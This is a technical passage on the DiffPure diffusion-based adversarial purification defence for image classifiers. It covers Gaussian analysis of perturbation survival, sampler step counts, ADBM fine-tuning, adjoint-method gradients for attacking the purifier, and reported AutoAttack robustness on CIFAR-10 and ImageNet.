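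Suppose that an "image" is a single number from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. After diffusion to $t^*$, the distribution is still Gaussian, with mean $\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu_0$ and variance $1-\alpha+\sigma_0^2\alpha$, so the score is known exactly and no network is needed. By Bayes' rule, the clean value belonging to a noisy value $x_{t^*}$ is Gaussian with

$$\text{mean}=\frac{(1-\alpha)\mu_0+\sigma_0^2\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_{t^*}}{1-\alpha+\sigma_0^2\alpha},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_0^2}{1-\alpha+\sigma_0^2\alpha}.$$

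An exact reverse process draws its output from this distribution. If the noisy value moves by one unit, the purified value moves by $\sigma_0^2\sqrt{\alpha}/(1-\alpha+\sigma_0^2\alpha)$. The forward step has already multiplied any shift in the input by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, so the share of the shift that survives the whole defence is

$$R=\frac{\sigma_0^2\,\alpha}{1-\alpha+\sigma_0^2\,\alpha}.$$

The paper goes no further than the gradient of the reverse step. This last formula and the values below follow from that gradient by arithmetic, using the assumed schedule.

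| $t^*$ | Data variance 0.01 | Data variance 0.1 | Data variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 13% | 60% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 46% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 4% | 27% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 16% | 66% |

At $t^*=0.1$, the purifier removes most of a shift in directions where the data vary little and keeps most of it in directions where they vary a lot. The formula does not include the size of the shift, so in a high-variance direction the purifier keeps the same fraction of a small perturbation as of a large one.

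On average the purified value is $\mu_0+R\,(x_a-\mu_0)$, so the purifier shrinks unusual but real features of the image towards the mean by the same factor as the attacker's shift. It replaces what it removes with random variation of variance $\sigma_0^2(1-R^2)$, which gives the purified values the same spread as the original data. With a data variance of 0.01, the output is almost entirely a new random draw.

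For Gaussian data with many dimensions, the formula holds separately along each principal direction. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so smooth changes have high variance and rapid changes from pixel to pixel have low variance. A Gaussian purifier would therefore remove fine speckle and leave smooth changes largely intact. The percentages are not predictions for DiffPure, because photographs are not Gaussian and a neural network can use context such as the position of an edge. But the Gaussian case suggests a more specific version of the original hypothesis, that whether purification removes a perturbation depends on whether the perturbation resembles the natural variation of the data.

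### Inference time and colour

Nie and colleagues name speed as one of two main limitations. They measured how long it took to classify one image on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor.

| Dataset and classifier | Without DiffPure | $t^*=0.05$ | $t^*=0.1$ | $t^*=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.055 s | 5.12 s | 10.56 s | 15.36 s |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.062 s | 5.58 s | 11.13 s | 17.14 s |

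DiffPure makes CIFAR-10 classification 190 times slower at $t^*=0.1$ and ImageNet classification 276 times slower at $t^*=0.15$. The time grows in proportion to $t^*$, at about a tenth of a second per update. Nie and colleagues conclude that the method is unsuitable for real-time tasks and suggest faster sampling methods as future work.

Nie and colleagues say the other limitation is that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to image colours. They do not report an experiment on this.

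The Gaussian example offers a possible explanation. Suppose the average red level varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.2. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 red values, so the variance in the direction of a uniform red tint is $1{,}024\times0.2^2$, or about 41. At $t^*=0.1$, more than 99% of such a tint would survive, because it is hard to distinguish from the normal variation in tint among photographs.

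### Fewer denoising steps

The obvious way to save time is to take fewer, longer steps. Two common samplers make this possible. Both start from the network's estimate of the noise, $n_\theta=-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;s_\theta$, and use it to estimate the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;n_\theta}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

DDIM then moves to a lower noise level $t'$ by adding part of the same estimated noise back:

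$$x_{t'}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t'}}\;\hat{x}_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t'}}\;n_\theta.$$

DDPM replaces some of the estimated noise with fresh random noise. With many steps, it is nearly the same as the solver in DiffPure.

Li and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 with 100 forward steps ($t^*=0.1$). They attacked with PGD at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, using 200 iterations, 20 EOT samples and gradients through the full purification process. They did not report robust accuracy for DDPM with one or two steps. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, gives the noise that the final Euler–Maruyama update would add.

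| Denoising steps | DDPM, standard | DDPM, robust | DDIM, standard | DDIM, robust | Noise from last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.49% | 45.83% | 93.50% | 41.21% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 84.77% | 41.02% | 92.18% | 41.02% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 68.75% | 31.25% | 92.38% | 42.16% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 29.10% | – | 91.79% | 41.02% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 17.58% | – | 91.80% | 41.41% | 0.46 |

With DDIM, a single network evaluation gives about the same robust accuracy as 100, and a standard accuracy less than two points lower. Li and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for one step on an NVIDIA 3090, 0.248 for five and 4.42 for 100, so the original objection about speed no longer applies to this variant. Short chains also make the defence easier to attack, because the attacker can compute gradients through every step.

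Li and colleagues attribute DDIM's stability to the absence of added randomness. DDPM may collapse simply because its last update adds noise that no later step removes, which would happen if their DDPM sampler works like the Euler–Maruyama method. This noise is considerable when the steps are long. With a single step, its standard deviation would be 0.46, larger than that of the noise added in the forward step.

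The version of DDPM in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* adds no noise in its last step, so with a single step it would be identical to DDIM. With five steps, its robust accuracy was 44.77% under a similar attack, compared with 31.25% in the table. The poor results for short DDPM chains therefore seem to depend on the implementation.

*Robust Evaluation* also varied the number of steps in the defence, again under PGD with EOT. More steps improved robustness, and DDPM benefited more than DDIM. In one of these tests the attacker always used five steps, however many the defence used, so the growing mismatch may explain part of the improvement. But robustness also improved when both used the same number of steps, from one to 20.

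At 100 steps, DDPM reached 45.83% and DDIM 41.21%, which suggests that adding fresh noise during denoising provides some protection. Nie and colleagues reported a much larger gap between random and deterministic sampling under AutoAttack.

### Several rounds of purification

A defender can also repeat the procedure, adding noise to the purified image and denoising it. GDMP, the purifier that guides the image towards the input, does this four times, with 36 forward and 36 denoising steps in each round. On CIFAR-10, *Robust Evaluation* tested repeated rounds, each with 100 forward and five denoising steps. Robust accuracy under PGD with EOT rose with the number of rounds, while standard accuracy fell.

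On ImageNet, with 200 forward steps per round and an l-infinity budget of 4/255, a second round of purification raised robust accuracy from 19.84% to 25.00% and lowered standard accuracy from 64.80% to 59.06%. Each robust accuracy is the lowest across attacks that imitated one or two rounds. The attacks used PGD with only 20 iterations.

The eight-round noise schedule described earlier came from these tests, in which robustness improved when the first few rounds added less noise than the later ones. The first six rounds are the same for every dataset, while the last two have 125 forward steps on CIFAR-10, 200 on ImageNet and 80 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. All rounds use DDPM.

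The Gaussian example suggests why several small rounds might work better than one large one (the calculation is not from the paper). The fractions of a shift that survive each round multiply. After the eight CIFAR-10 rounds, 64% of a shift survives where the data variance is 1, and about 5% where it is 0.1. A single round at $t^*\approx0.206$ also leaves 64% where the variance is 1, but 15% where it is 0.1. Splitting the noise therefore removes more of the low-variance perturbation for the same loss of high-variance content.

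The schedule's measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10 and an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the schedule kept:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack (black-box) | 89.38% |
| FAB | 89.18% |
| BPDA with EOT | 88.40% |
| DeepFool | 82.32% |
| FMN | 80.86% |
| PGD with EOT | 55.82% |

DeepFool and FMN, like FAB, search for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision. The schedule's robust accuracy was seven to nine points higher than DiffPure's, which was 81.45% under BPDA with EOT and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. Standard accuracy was nearly the same, at 90.16% with the schedule and 90.07% for DiffPure. On SVHN, the schedule had 49.65% robust accuracy under PGD with EOT, compared with 34.30% for DiffPure at $t^*=0.075$, but its standard accuracy was lower, at 95.55% compared with 97.85%.

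Even 55.82% is probably too high an estimate of robust accuracy. One run of the CIFAR-10 defence takes 470 denoising steps, far too many to compute the gradient directly, so the attacker used surrogate processes. Attacks with six different surrogates gave robust accuracies between 55.82% and 62.73%. The surrogate that gave the lowest figure had only seven denoising steps, spread over three rounds. An attack using a closer imitation of the defence might find more adversarial examples.

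The schedule also takes a lot of computation. The ten runs it averages need 4,700 network evaluations per CIFAR-10 image, 47 times as many as DiffPure at $t^*=0.1$. At the V100 speed given above, they would take about eight minutes if run one after another.

### Training the reverse path on adversarial images

All the variants so far use a diffusion model trained only on noisy versions of clean images. Li and colleagues argue that DiffPure relies on diffused adversarial images being close to diffused clean ones, which happens only when the noise is strong enough to damage the content. For their adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM), they fine-tune a pretrained diffusion model so that its reverse path starts from a diffused adversarial image and ends at the clean one.

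Let $a=x_a-x$ be the adversarial perturbation, which is known during training. The noisy training image at time $t$ is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\;x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon+c_t\,a,\qquad c_t=\frac{\alpha_{t^*}(1-\alpha_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(1-\alpha_{t^*})}.$$

At $t=t^*$, the factor $c_t$ equals $\sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}$, so the training image is exactly what the forward step produces from the attacked picture. At $t=0$, the factor is zero and only the clean image remains. The values in between follow from requiring that the defender can compute each reverse step without knowing $a$.

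An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$. ADBM learns to predict

$$\epsilon+\frac{c_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\;a,$$

so that subtracting the predicted noise also subtracts the perturbation. After training, the defence runs as before with the new weights, and any of the usual samplers will work.

Li and colleagues obtain the perturbations by passing the model's estimate of the clean image to a classifier and running three PGD steps that increase the classifier's loss. They keep the classifier's weights fixed, and they hold $t$ and $\epsilon$ constant within each training step to avoid averaging over many random draws. Removing any one of the classifier, the fixed $t$ or the fixed $\epsilon$ lowered average robust accuracy from 53.5% to about 50%. Fine-tuning takes 30,000 steps, roughly a tenth of the original training.

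The following results are for CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-70-16 and five DDIM steps, under PGD with 200 iterations, 20 EOT samples and full gradients. The l-1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values.

| Threat model | DiffPure | ADBM |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (standard accuracy) | 92.5% | 91.9% |
| l-infinity, budget 8/255 | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| l-1, budget 12 | 44.3% | 49.6% |
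| l-2, budget 1 | 60.8% | 63.3% |

Li and colleagues fine-tuned ADBM using only l-infinity perturbations, so its gains against l-1 and l-2 attacks show that the benefit extends to other threat models. The standard deviations are around two points, so the l-2 gain is uncertain on its own. However, ADBM also had higher average robust accuracy than DiffPure on SVHN (54.9% compared with 49.7%) and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet (48.4% compared with 45.4%). With a single DDIM step on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks was 45.7%, compared with 43.0% for DiffPure.

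Adversarial training is still far ahead on the type of attack used in training. The best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison kept 70.72% accuracy under l-infinity AutoAttack, but only 8.48% under l-1 attacks and 28.98% under l-2 attacks.

A theorem in the same work bounds the expected squared error of the purified image after one DDIM step by a multiple of the training loss. Purification would be perfect if the loss were zero, but in practice the loss cannot reach zero, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one and the network can only predict an average over them. The theorem is therefore more useful for justifying the training target than for guaranteeing that the defence works.

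ADBM's purifier is also less independent of the classifier, since it is trained with a particular classifier and attack budget. To test how much this matters, Li and colleagues trained ADBM with WideResNet-70-16 and then placed it in front of other CIFAR-10 classifiers. With WideResNet-28-10, average robust accuracy over the three threat models was 52.9%, almost the same as the 53.1% for a purifier trained with that classifier. With a vision transformer it was 43.2%, compared with 45.1% for a purifier trained with the transformer and 39.5% for DiffPure.

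## The adjoint method for gradients through the purifier

An attacker who wants to fool a classifier behind DiffPure needs to know how a small change to the input changes the classifier's loss. On CIFAR-10, about 100 denoising steps lie between the two. Number the images by the steps that remain, so that $\hat x_N$ is the noisy image and $\hat x_0$ the purified one. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_a}\mathcal L=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;M_N^{\top}M_{N-1}^{\top}\cdots M_1^{\top}\;\nabla_{\hat x_0}\mathcal L,\qquad M_k=\frac{\partial \hat x_{k-1}}{\partial \hat x_k}.$$

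The last factor is the classifier's gradient at the purified image. Each matrix $M_k$ describes how a small change to the image before a step affects the image after it, and $\sqrt{\alpha}$ accounts for the fading in the forward step.

BPDA usually replaces everything in front of the classifier's gradient with the identity, which is a poor approximation in the Gaussian example. At $t^*=0.1$, the true gradient is 90% of the BPDA gradient in a direction where the data variance is 1, but only 8% where it is 0.01. A BPDA attacker therefore uses much of the perturbation budget on changes that the purifier removes, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. An accurate test needs the whole product, including the factors that BPDA replaces.

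### Memory and computing time

Backpropagation evaluates the product from right to left, starting with the classifier's gradient. To pass a gradient through a network layer, it generally needs the layer's inputs from the forward pass. Ordinary backpropagation through the solver therefore has to store these inputs for every layer at every denoising step, so memory grows in proportion to the number of steps.

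The memory requirements are large. In the CIFAR-10 tests in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, at most 20 denoising steps fit in 40 GB. At the same rate, 100 steps would need about 200 GB. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five steps of a 2 GB model for 256 × 256 images can take up to 25 GB. DiffPure takes 150 steps on ImageNet images of that size, which at that rate would need up to 750 GB. Nie and colleagues recommend one to four GPUs with 32 GB each for running their code.

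Computing time is a separate problem. An attack with 100 iterations and 20 EOT samples runs the purifier 2,000 times for each image. With 100 denoising steps, this makes

$$100\times20\times100=200{,}000$$

forward evaluations of the diffusion network per image, before any backward passes. At the V100 speed given earlier, 10.56 seconds per purification, the forward evaluations alone would take almost six hours for one image and about 125 days for 512 images, if the processor handled them one at a time. Batches shorten this, but the cost explains why Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on only 512 images. They mention 50 to 150 network evaluations per attack iteration, which matches a single purification. With 20 EOT samples, the number is 20 times as high.

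### The adjoint equation from one solver step

The adjoint method solves the memory problem but not the time problem. It treats the gradient as a quantity that changes along the denoising path and computes it by solving a separate differential equation. This equation can be derived from a single step of the solver.

With $f(x,t)=-\tfrac12\beta(t)[x+2s_\theta(x,t)]$ for the drift, the Euler–Maruyama update given earlier becomes

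$$\hat x_{t-h}=\hat x_t-h\,f(\hat x_t,t)+\sqrt{h\,\beta(t)}\,z.$$

Now let $a_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $\hat x_t$. The noise in this step does not depend on $\hat x_t$, so it disappears when the step is differentiated, and the chain rule gives

$$a_t=\Big(I-h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(\hat x_t,t)\Big)^{\!\top}a_{t-h}.$$

Subtracting $a_{t-h}$, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ go to zero leads to the adjoint equation:

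$$\frac{da}{dt}=-\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}a=\tfrac12\beta(t)\Big[a+2\Big(\frac{\partial s_\theta}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}a\Big].$$

The adjoint computation starts at $t=0$ with the classifier's gradient and runs up to $t^*$. Multiplying the result by $\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}$ gives the gradient with respect to the attacked image.

The solver only needs the product of the transposed Jacobian $(\partial s_\theta/\partial x)^\top$ with the vector $a$, which one backward pass through the network computes. It never has to write out the Jacobian itself, which would have almost 39 billion entries for a 256 × 256 colour image.

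### Proposition 3.3 and the same random path

The adjoint equation requires the image $\hat x_t$ at every time, because the Jacobian depends on it. After purification, however, only the final image is left in memory. The adjoint method therefore solves for the image and the gradient together, from 0 to $t^*$. This is the augmented equation of Proposition 3.3 in the DiffPure paper. With the sign from the derivation above, and with $w$ for the random path used during purification, it is

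$$d\begin{pmatrix}x\\a\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}f(x,t)\\-\big(\tfrac{\partial f}{\partial x}\big)^{\!\top}a\end{pmatrix}dt+\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{\beta(t)}\\0\end{pmatrix}dw(1-t).$$

The first row undoes the purification by following the same random path backwards, so each step subtracts the noise that the purifier added at that point. New noise would lead to a different image, and the gradient would not match the purification that was run.

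Li, Wong and colleagues (2020) developed the general method on which the proposition relies in *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations*. They also introduced the virtual Brownian tree, an algorithm that reproduces the random path from a single stored seed. It repeatedly halves the time interval and draws the value at each midpoint from its distribution given the values at the two ends. This distribution is Gaussian, with a mean equal to the average of those two values and a variance of a quarter of the interval's length. The same seed always produces the same draws, so the program can recompute any point of the path as needed.

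The zero in the second row means that no noise is added directly to the gradient. The general method includes such noise because the amount of noise may depend on the current state, whereas in DiffPure it depends only on time. The gradient is still random, but only because the images at which the solver evaluates the Jacobian are random. An attacker who uses EOT therefore solves the augmented equation separately for each of the 20 paths.

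Li, Wong and colleagues show that reversing the signs of an equation in the usual Itô form and running it backwards can reconstruct the wrong path. The equation must first be converted to the Stratonovich form, which defines the random integral symmetrically in time. DiffPure's noise depends only on time, so the two forms coincide and no conversion is needed.

The solver needs to hold only the current image, the current gradient and the internal values of one network evaluation. Li, Wong and colleagues compare the costs for $L$ solver steps, where $D$ is the number of state variables and parameters:

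| Method | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying derivatives forward with the solution | constant | proportional to $LD$ |
| Backpropagation through the solver | proportional to $L$ | proportional to $L$ |
| Stochastic adjoint | constant | proportional to $L\log L$ |

The logarithm comes from looking up values in the Brownian tree. The adjoint method needs more network evaluations than backpropagation because the solver has to run the network forwards again to retrace the images. The attack described above therefore takes 400,000 forward evaluations and 200,000 backward passes per image.

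### A missing minus sign

The printed proposition gives the second row as $\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}a$, without the minus sign that appears in the equation above. It also omits the transpose, which may be only a matter of notation.

The proof seems to lose a minus sign in its last lines. To apply the general method, Nie and colleagues rewrite the reverse equation so that time increases, with a new drift $f_{\text{fwd}}(x,t)=-f(x,1-t)$. The general method gives the gradient row in terms of $f_{\text{fwd}}$ with a plus sign, so substituting $f$ back should turn it into a minus. They substitute correctly in the image row, but in the gradient row they replace $f_{\text{fwd}}$ with $f$ and leave the sign unchanged.

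The Gaussian example confirms this, since solving the adjoint equation with the minus sign gives the known gradient of the purified value with respect to the noisy one, while solving it without the minus sign gives the reciprocal. For a data variance of 0.01 at $t^*=0.1$, with the noise schedule assumed in the earlier sections, the correct value is 0.084 and the reciprocal is 11.9. An attacker who used the printed equation would favour the changes that the purifier removes most thoroughly.

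The error probably did not affect the experiments. Nie and colleagues used `adjoint_sdeint` from torchsde, the library that Li, Wong and colleagues published with their method. In that method, the user supplies the drift of the original equation and the algorithm builds the augmented equation from it. The reported gradient check also gave the result expected with the correct sign.

### The checks in 2022

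Nie and colleagues checked the gradients on the Gaussian example, with a mean of zero and five data variances between 0.01 and 1. They solved the equations with Euler–Maruyama at several step sizes and compared the adjoint gradient with the formula. The relative error fell steadily as the steps shrank, at the same rate for all five variances.

Their other check was the robustness test with a step size of 0.0001, mentioned earlier, in which robust accuracy barely changed. They call it a sanity check and give no figures.

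The Gaussian check leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is the effect of reconstruction errors on the gradient. The score of a Gaussian is linear in $x$, so the drift is too, and its derivative is the same for every image. The second row of the augmented equation then does not depend on the first, and the gradient would be correct even if the solver reconstructed the images badly. A neural network's Jacobian changes from image to image, so errors in the reconstructed images do affect the gradient.

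The test with smaller steps is more relevant because it used the real network. If the larger step had caused most of the attack's weakness, steps a tenth as long should have made the attack noticeably stronger. But robust accuracy measures gradient quality only indirectly. An attack that is weak for another reason, such as too few iterations, can give the same result with both step sizes. A direct test would compare the adjoint gradient with ordinary backpropagation on a chain short enough to fit into memory. Twenty steps of 0.001 would have been feasible on CIFAR-10, going by the 40 GB limit above. The DiffPure paper's gradient check does not include this comparison.

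### Errors in the reconstructed images

The reconstruction is inexact because the Euler–Maruyama method is not reversible. During purification, the solver evaluates the drift at the image before the step. When it solves backwards, it starts from the image after the step and evaluates the drift there. Suppose that it starts from exactly the right image $\hat x_{t-h}$ and subtracts exactly the right noise. The reconstructed image $\tilde x_t$ then still differs from the original:

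$$\tilde x_t-\hat x_t=h\,\big[f(\hat x_{t-h},\,t-h)-f(\hat x_t,\,t)\big].$$

The error would be zero only if the drift were the same at both ends of the step. Recovering the image exactly would require solving an equation in which the unknown image is an input to the network.

These errors can also grow, because denoising pulls nearby images together and running it backwards drives them apart. The Gaussian example shows the size of this effect at $t^*=0.1$, with figures calculated here for the continuous equation. The middle column shows how far apart two noisy values end up if they start one unit apart and receive the same noise during purification. The last column shows how much the backward solution magnifies an error made near $t=0$.

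| Data variance | Difference left after denoising | Growth of an error when solving backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 2.0 times |
| 0.01 | 0.084 | 12 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 1,100 times |

The better a purifier removes small differences, the harder it is to run backwards accurately. For a data variance of 0.01, the errors of all 100 steps add up to a reconstruction error at $t^*$ with a standard deviation of about 0.03, a tenth of the standard deviation of the noisy value itself. This error does no harm in the Gaussian example. With a neural network, the solver evaluates the Jacobian at slightly wrong images, which could matter more than the size of the error suggests. Training fits the network's output to the score but does not directly constrain the derivative of that output, which may vary sharply between similar images.

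*Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE* (Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues, 2020) described this problem two years before DiffPure. Zhuang and colleagues studied neural ordinary differential equations, networks that compute their output by solving a differential equation without noise. They show that for solvers of odd order, which include Euler's method, the errors of the forward and backward solutions have the same sign and cannot cancel. In one demonstration, they solved an equation defined by a random 3 × 3 filter forwards from an image and then backwards, and the reconstruction differed visibly from the original. *MALI* (2021) attributes the gradient error to the same mismatch between forward and backward solutions and proposes a solver that can accurately recover the forward path.

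The errors were large enough to affect training. Zhuang and colleagues recorded the state at each step of the forward solution and reused these states in the backward pass. On image classification, networks trained this way had half the error rate of networks trained with the adjoint. The result does not apply directly to DiffPure, because the equations Zhuang and colleagues used had no noise and their solvers chose the step size automatically. In DiffPure, the noise makes the image, and therefore the drift, change more within each step, which increases the error in the formula above.

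For stochastic equations, Li, Wong and colleagues prove that the computed gradient approaches the exact one as the step size goes to zero, and show that Euler–Maruyama meets the theorem's conditions. The proof assumes that the drift has bounded derivatives of every order with respect to the state. It does not give the size of the error at a given step size, and they name the rate of convergence as an open question. In their tests on three equations with known solutions, the error fell as they made the solver more precise.

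### The gradient of the equation and the gradient of the program

Nie and colleagues say that the adjoint method computes "full gradients", but Li, Sun and colleagues call the same gradients approximate in *ADBM*. Part of the disagreement is over which function is being differentiated.

In theory, the adjoint equation gives the exact gradient of the continuous reverse equation. But the defence that an attacker has to beat is a program with a finite number of steps. Once the random numbers are fixed, this program is a deterministic function of the input, and its exact gradient is the matrix product at the start of this section. The two gradients agree only in the limit of infinitely small steps.

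The Gaussian example again allows an exact comparison (calculated here for a data variance of 0.01, $t^*=0.1$ and a step size of 0.001). The program's own gradient is about 3.6% smaller than that of the continuous equation. The adjoint gradient, solved with the same step size, is 2.8% smaller, so in this case it is closer to the program's gradient than to the formula for the continuous gradient, which Nie and colleagues used as the standard. The differences are all small because the example has no errors from wrong images.

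Testing the defence requires the gradient of the 100-step program. Backpropagation through those 100 steps gives it exactly, however crudely they approximate the continuous equation. A solver would not give this gradient even if it handled the continuous equation perfectly.

How much the difference matters depends on the attack. PGD with an l-infinity budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so shrinking the whole gradient by a few per cent has no effect. Errors that vary from entry to entry are more harmful, because they can reverse the sign of small entries. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) found that adjoint gradients were less accurate than those from backpropagation in FrameFlow and AlphaFlow, two generative models of protein structure. For FrameFlow, with step sizes between 1/25 and 1/100, the total error could be considerable, although the error per dimension was small.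 These models do not add noise, and their steps are at least ten times as long as DiffPure's.

Another defence, SODEF, provides a more direct example. It passes the input through a differential equation designed to converge to a stable point, which the classifier can then identify correctly. *Robust Evaluation* reports that SODEF's robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 57.76% with adjoint gradients and 49.28% with backpropagation. The classifier without SODEF had 53.69%, so SODEF reduced robustness but appeared to improve it when evaluated with the adjoint. Convergence to a stable point may have made the adjoint gradients less accurate, since paths that merge when the equation is solved forward separate when it is solved backward. DiffPure's robust accuracy was also much lower in later evaluations that did not use the adjoint.

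Discarding the intermediate images saves very little memory. For one CIFAR-10 image, all 100 take up about 1.2 MB in the usual 32-bit format. For an ImageNet image, 150 take up about 118 MB. Ordinary backpropagation uses almost all its memory to store the values inside the network. A program can instead save only the images and recompute those values one step at a time to get the exact gradient of its own computation, but this still takes a long time. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, acknowledge that computing gradients accurately and quickly remains difficult for their own purifier and for earlier ones, which makes such defences hard to evaluate.

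## The robustness reported in 2022

Adjoint gradients let Nie and colleagues run AutoAttack against the whole of DiffPure. Researchers already used this ensemble of attacks to rank adversarially trained classifiers, so the same attack could test both a purifier and its main competitors. Most earlier work on purification lacked this comparison.

### The test protocol

The competing classifiers came mainly from RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Nie and colleagues used its code and default attack settings. They measured standard accuracy on the whole test set, but attacking DiffPure took too long for that, so they measured robust accuracy on a fixed random sample of 512 test images. They tested most of the competing classifiers on the same sample.

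The RAND and STANDARD versions of AutoAttack both used adjoint gradients against DiffPure. RAND averaged 20 gradients at each step, while STANDARD does not average gradients by default. The published robust accuracy is the lower of the two results.

The instructions published with the code recommend three random seeds for the error bars. They also split the images into batches, eight for CIFAR-10 and 32 for ImageNet, and average the results across them. The error bars therefore show how much the result varies with the random numbers in the attack and the defence, but not the uncertainty from testing only 512 images. For a robust accuracy of 70%, that uncertainty is a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points, five times the 0.39 points printed beside the main CIFAR-10 result.

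Nie and colleagues checked the 512-image subset by comparing 25 results for rival classifiers on it with the RobustBench figures for the whole test set. They report that most differed by less than 1.5 points and that the ranking stayed the same. In their tables, 16 of the 25 differ by less than that, and the largest difference is 3.01 points. However, three pairs of closely matched rivals swapped places in the ranking.

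The subset was also slightly easier than the full set in the l-infinity tests. Rival defences scored on average 1.2 points higher on it for CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points higher for ImageNet, but about the same in the l-2 tests. The difference matters little when two defences are tested on the same images, but more when a rival's figure comes from another paper.

### CIFAR-10

The table below gives results under l-infinity AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. "Extra data" means training photographs from outside the CIFAR-10 training set. For each group, the table lists the rival with the highest robust accuracy.

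| Classifier | Defence | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | DiffPure, $t^*=0.1$ | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial training, no extra data | 87.50% | 65.24% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial training, extra data | 89.48% | 62.70% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure, $t^*=0.1$ | 90.07% | 71.29% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Adversarial training, no extra data | 88.74% | 66.60% |
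| WideResNet-70-16 | Adversarial training, extra data | 92.23% | 68.56% |

DiffPure beats the best competing methods without extra data by 5.40 points on the smaller network and 4.69 on the larger one. (The paper's text gives the first gap as 5.44.) Both competing methods came from Gowal and colleagues, who in 2021 enlarged their training set with images from generative models and found that diffusion models worked best for this. The comparison is therefore partly between using a diffusion model during training and using one at test time.

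The lead of 5.40 points is about 28 of the 512 images. If the two defences had been tested on separate random samples, the standard error of the difference would be 2.9 points. Because they were tested on the same images, the standard error is probably smaller, but calculating it would require both defences' results for each image.

Under l-2 AutoAttack with a budget of 0.5, the two approaches were about equal:

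| Classifier | Defence | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | DiffPure, $t^*=0.075$ | 91.03% | 78.58% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial training, no extra data | 91.79% | 78.32% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial training, extra data | 92.23% | 77.93% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure, $t^*=0.075$ | 92.68% | 80.60% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Adversarial training, no extra data | 92.41% | 80.86% |
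| WideResNet-70-16 | Adversarial training, extra data | 95.74% | 81.44% |

DiffPure's robust accuracy is 0.26 points higher than that of the best rival without extra data on the smaller network and 0.26 points lower on the larger one. Each gap is about one image out of 512. On WideResNet-70-16, the rival with extra data beats DiffPure by 0.84 points in robust accuracy and about three points in standard accuracy.

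Nie and colleagues note that the competing defenses were trained for the specific type of attack in each test, whereas DiffPure was not. This is true of the diffusion model's weights, but the choice of $t^*$ depended on the threat model.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against l-infinity AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 and set $t^*$ to 0.15. None of the methods they compared it with used extra data.

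| Classifier | DiffPure, standard | DiffPure, robust | Best rival, standard | Best rival, robust | Gap in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 64.02% | 37.89% | 3.04 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 68.46% | 39.25% | 5.14 |
| DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% | 66.50% | 35.50% | 7.68 |

DiffPure is ahead in both columns for all three classifiers. The ResNet-50 result is the least certain, since DiffPure's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.96 points across runs and its lead is only 3.04 points.

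Nie and colleagues emphasize the large gap between DiffPure and its rival on DeiT-S, a vision transformer. DiffPure was slightly less robust with DeiT-S than with WideResNet-50-2, so the gap is mostly due to a weaker rival. Training recipes for convolutional networks do not carry over directly to transformers, and adversarial training for transformers was less developed at the time. The rival's figure also comes from its own paper. The four ImageNet rivals that Nie and colleagues ran themselves scored 0.7 to 2.9 points higher on the 512 images than on the whole test set, so a comparison on the same images might reduce the gap by a point or two.

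### Attacks that the defences did not train for

A purifier that never trains on attacks should handle unfamiliar attacks better than adversarial training does. To test this, Nie and colleagues put DiffPure in front of a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-10 and used the same setting, $t^*=0.125$, against three kinds of attack. Two were AutoAttack, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and an l-2 budget of 1. The third was StAdv, which moves pixels.

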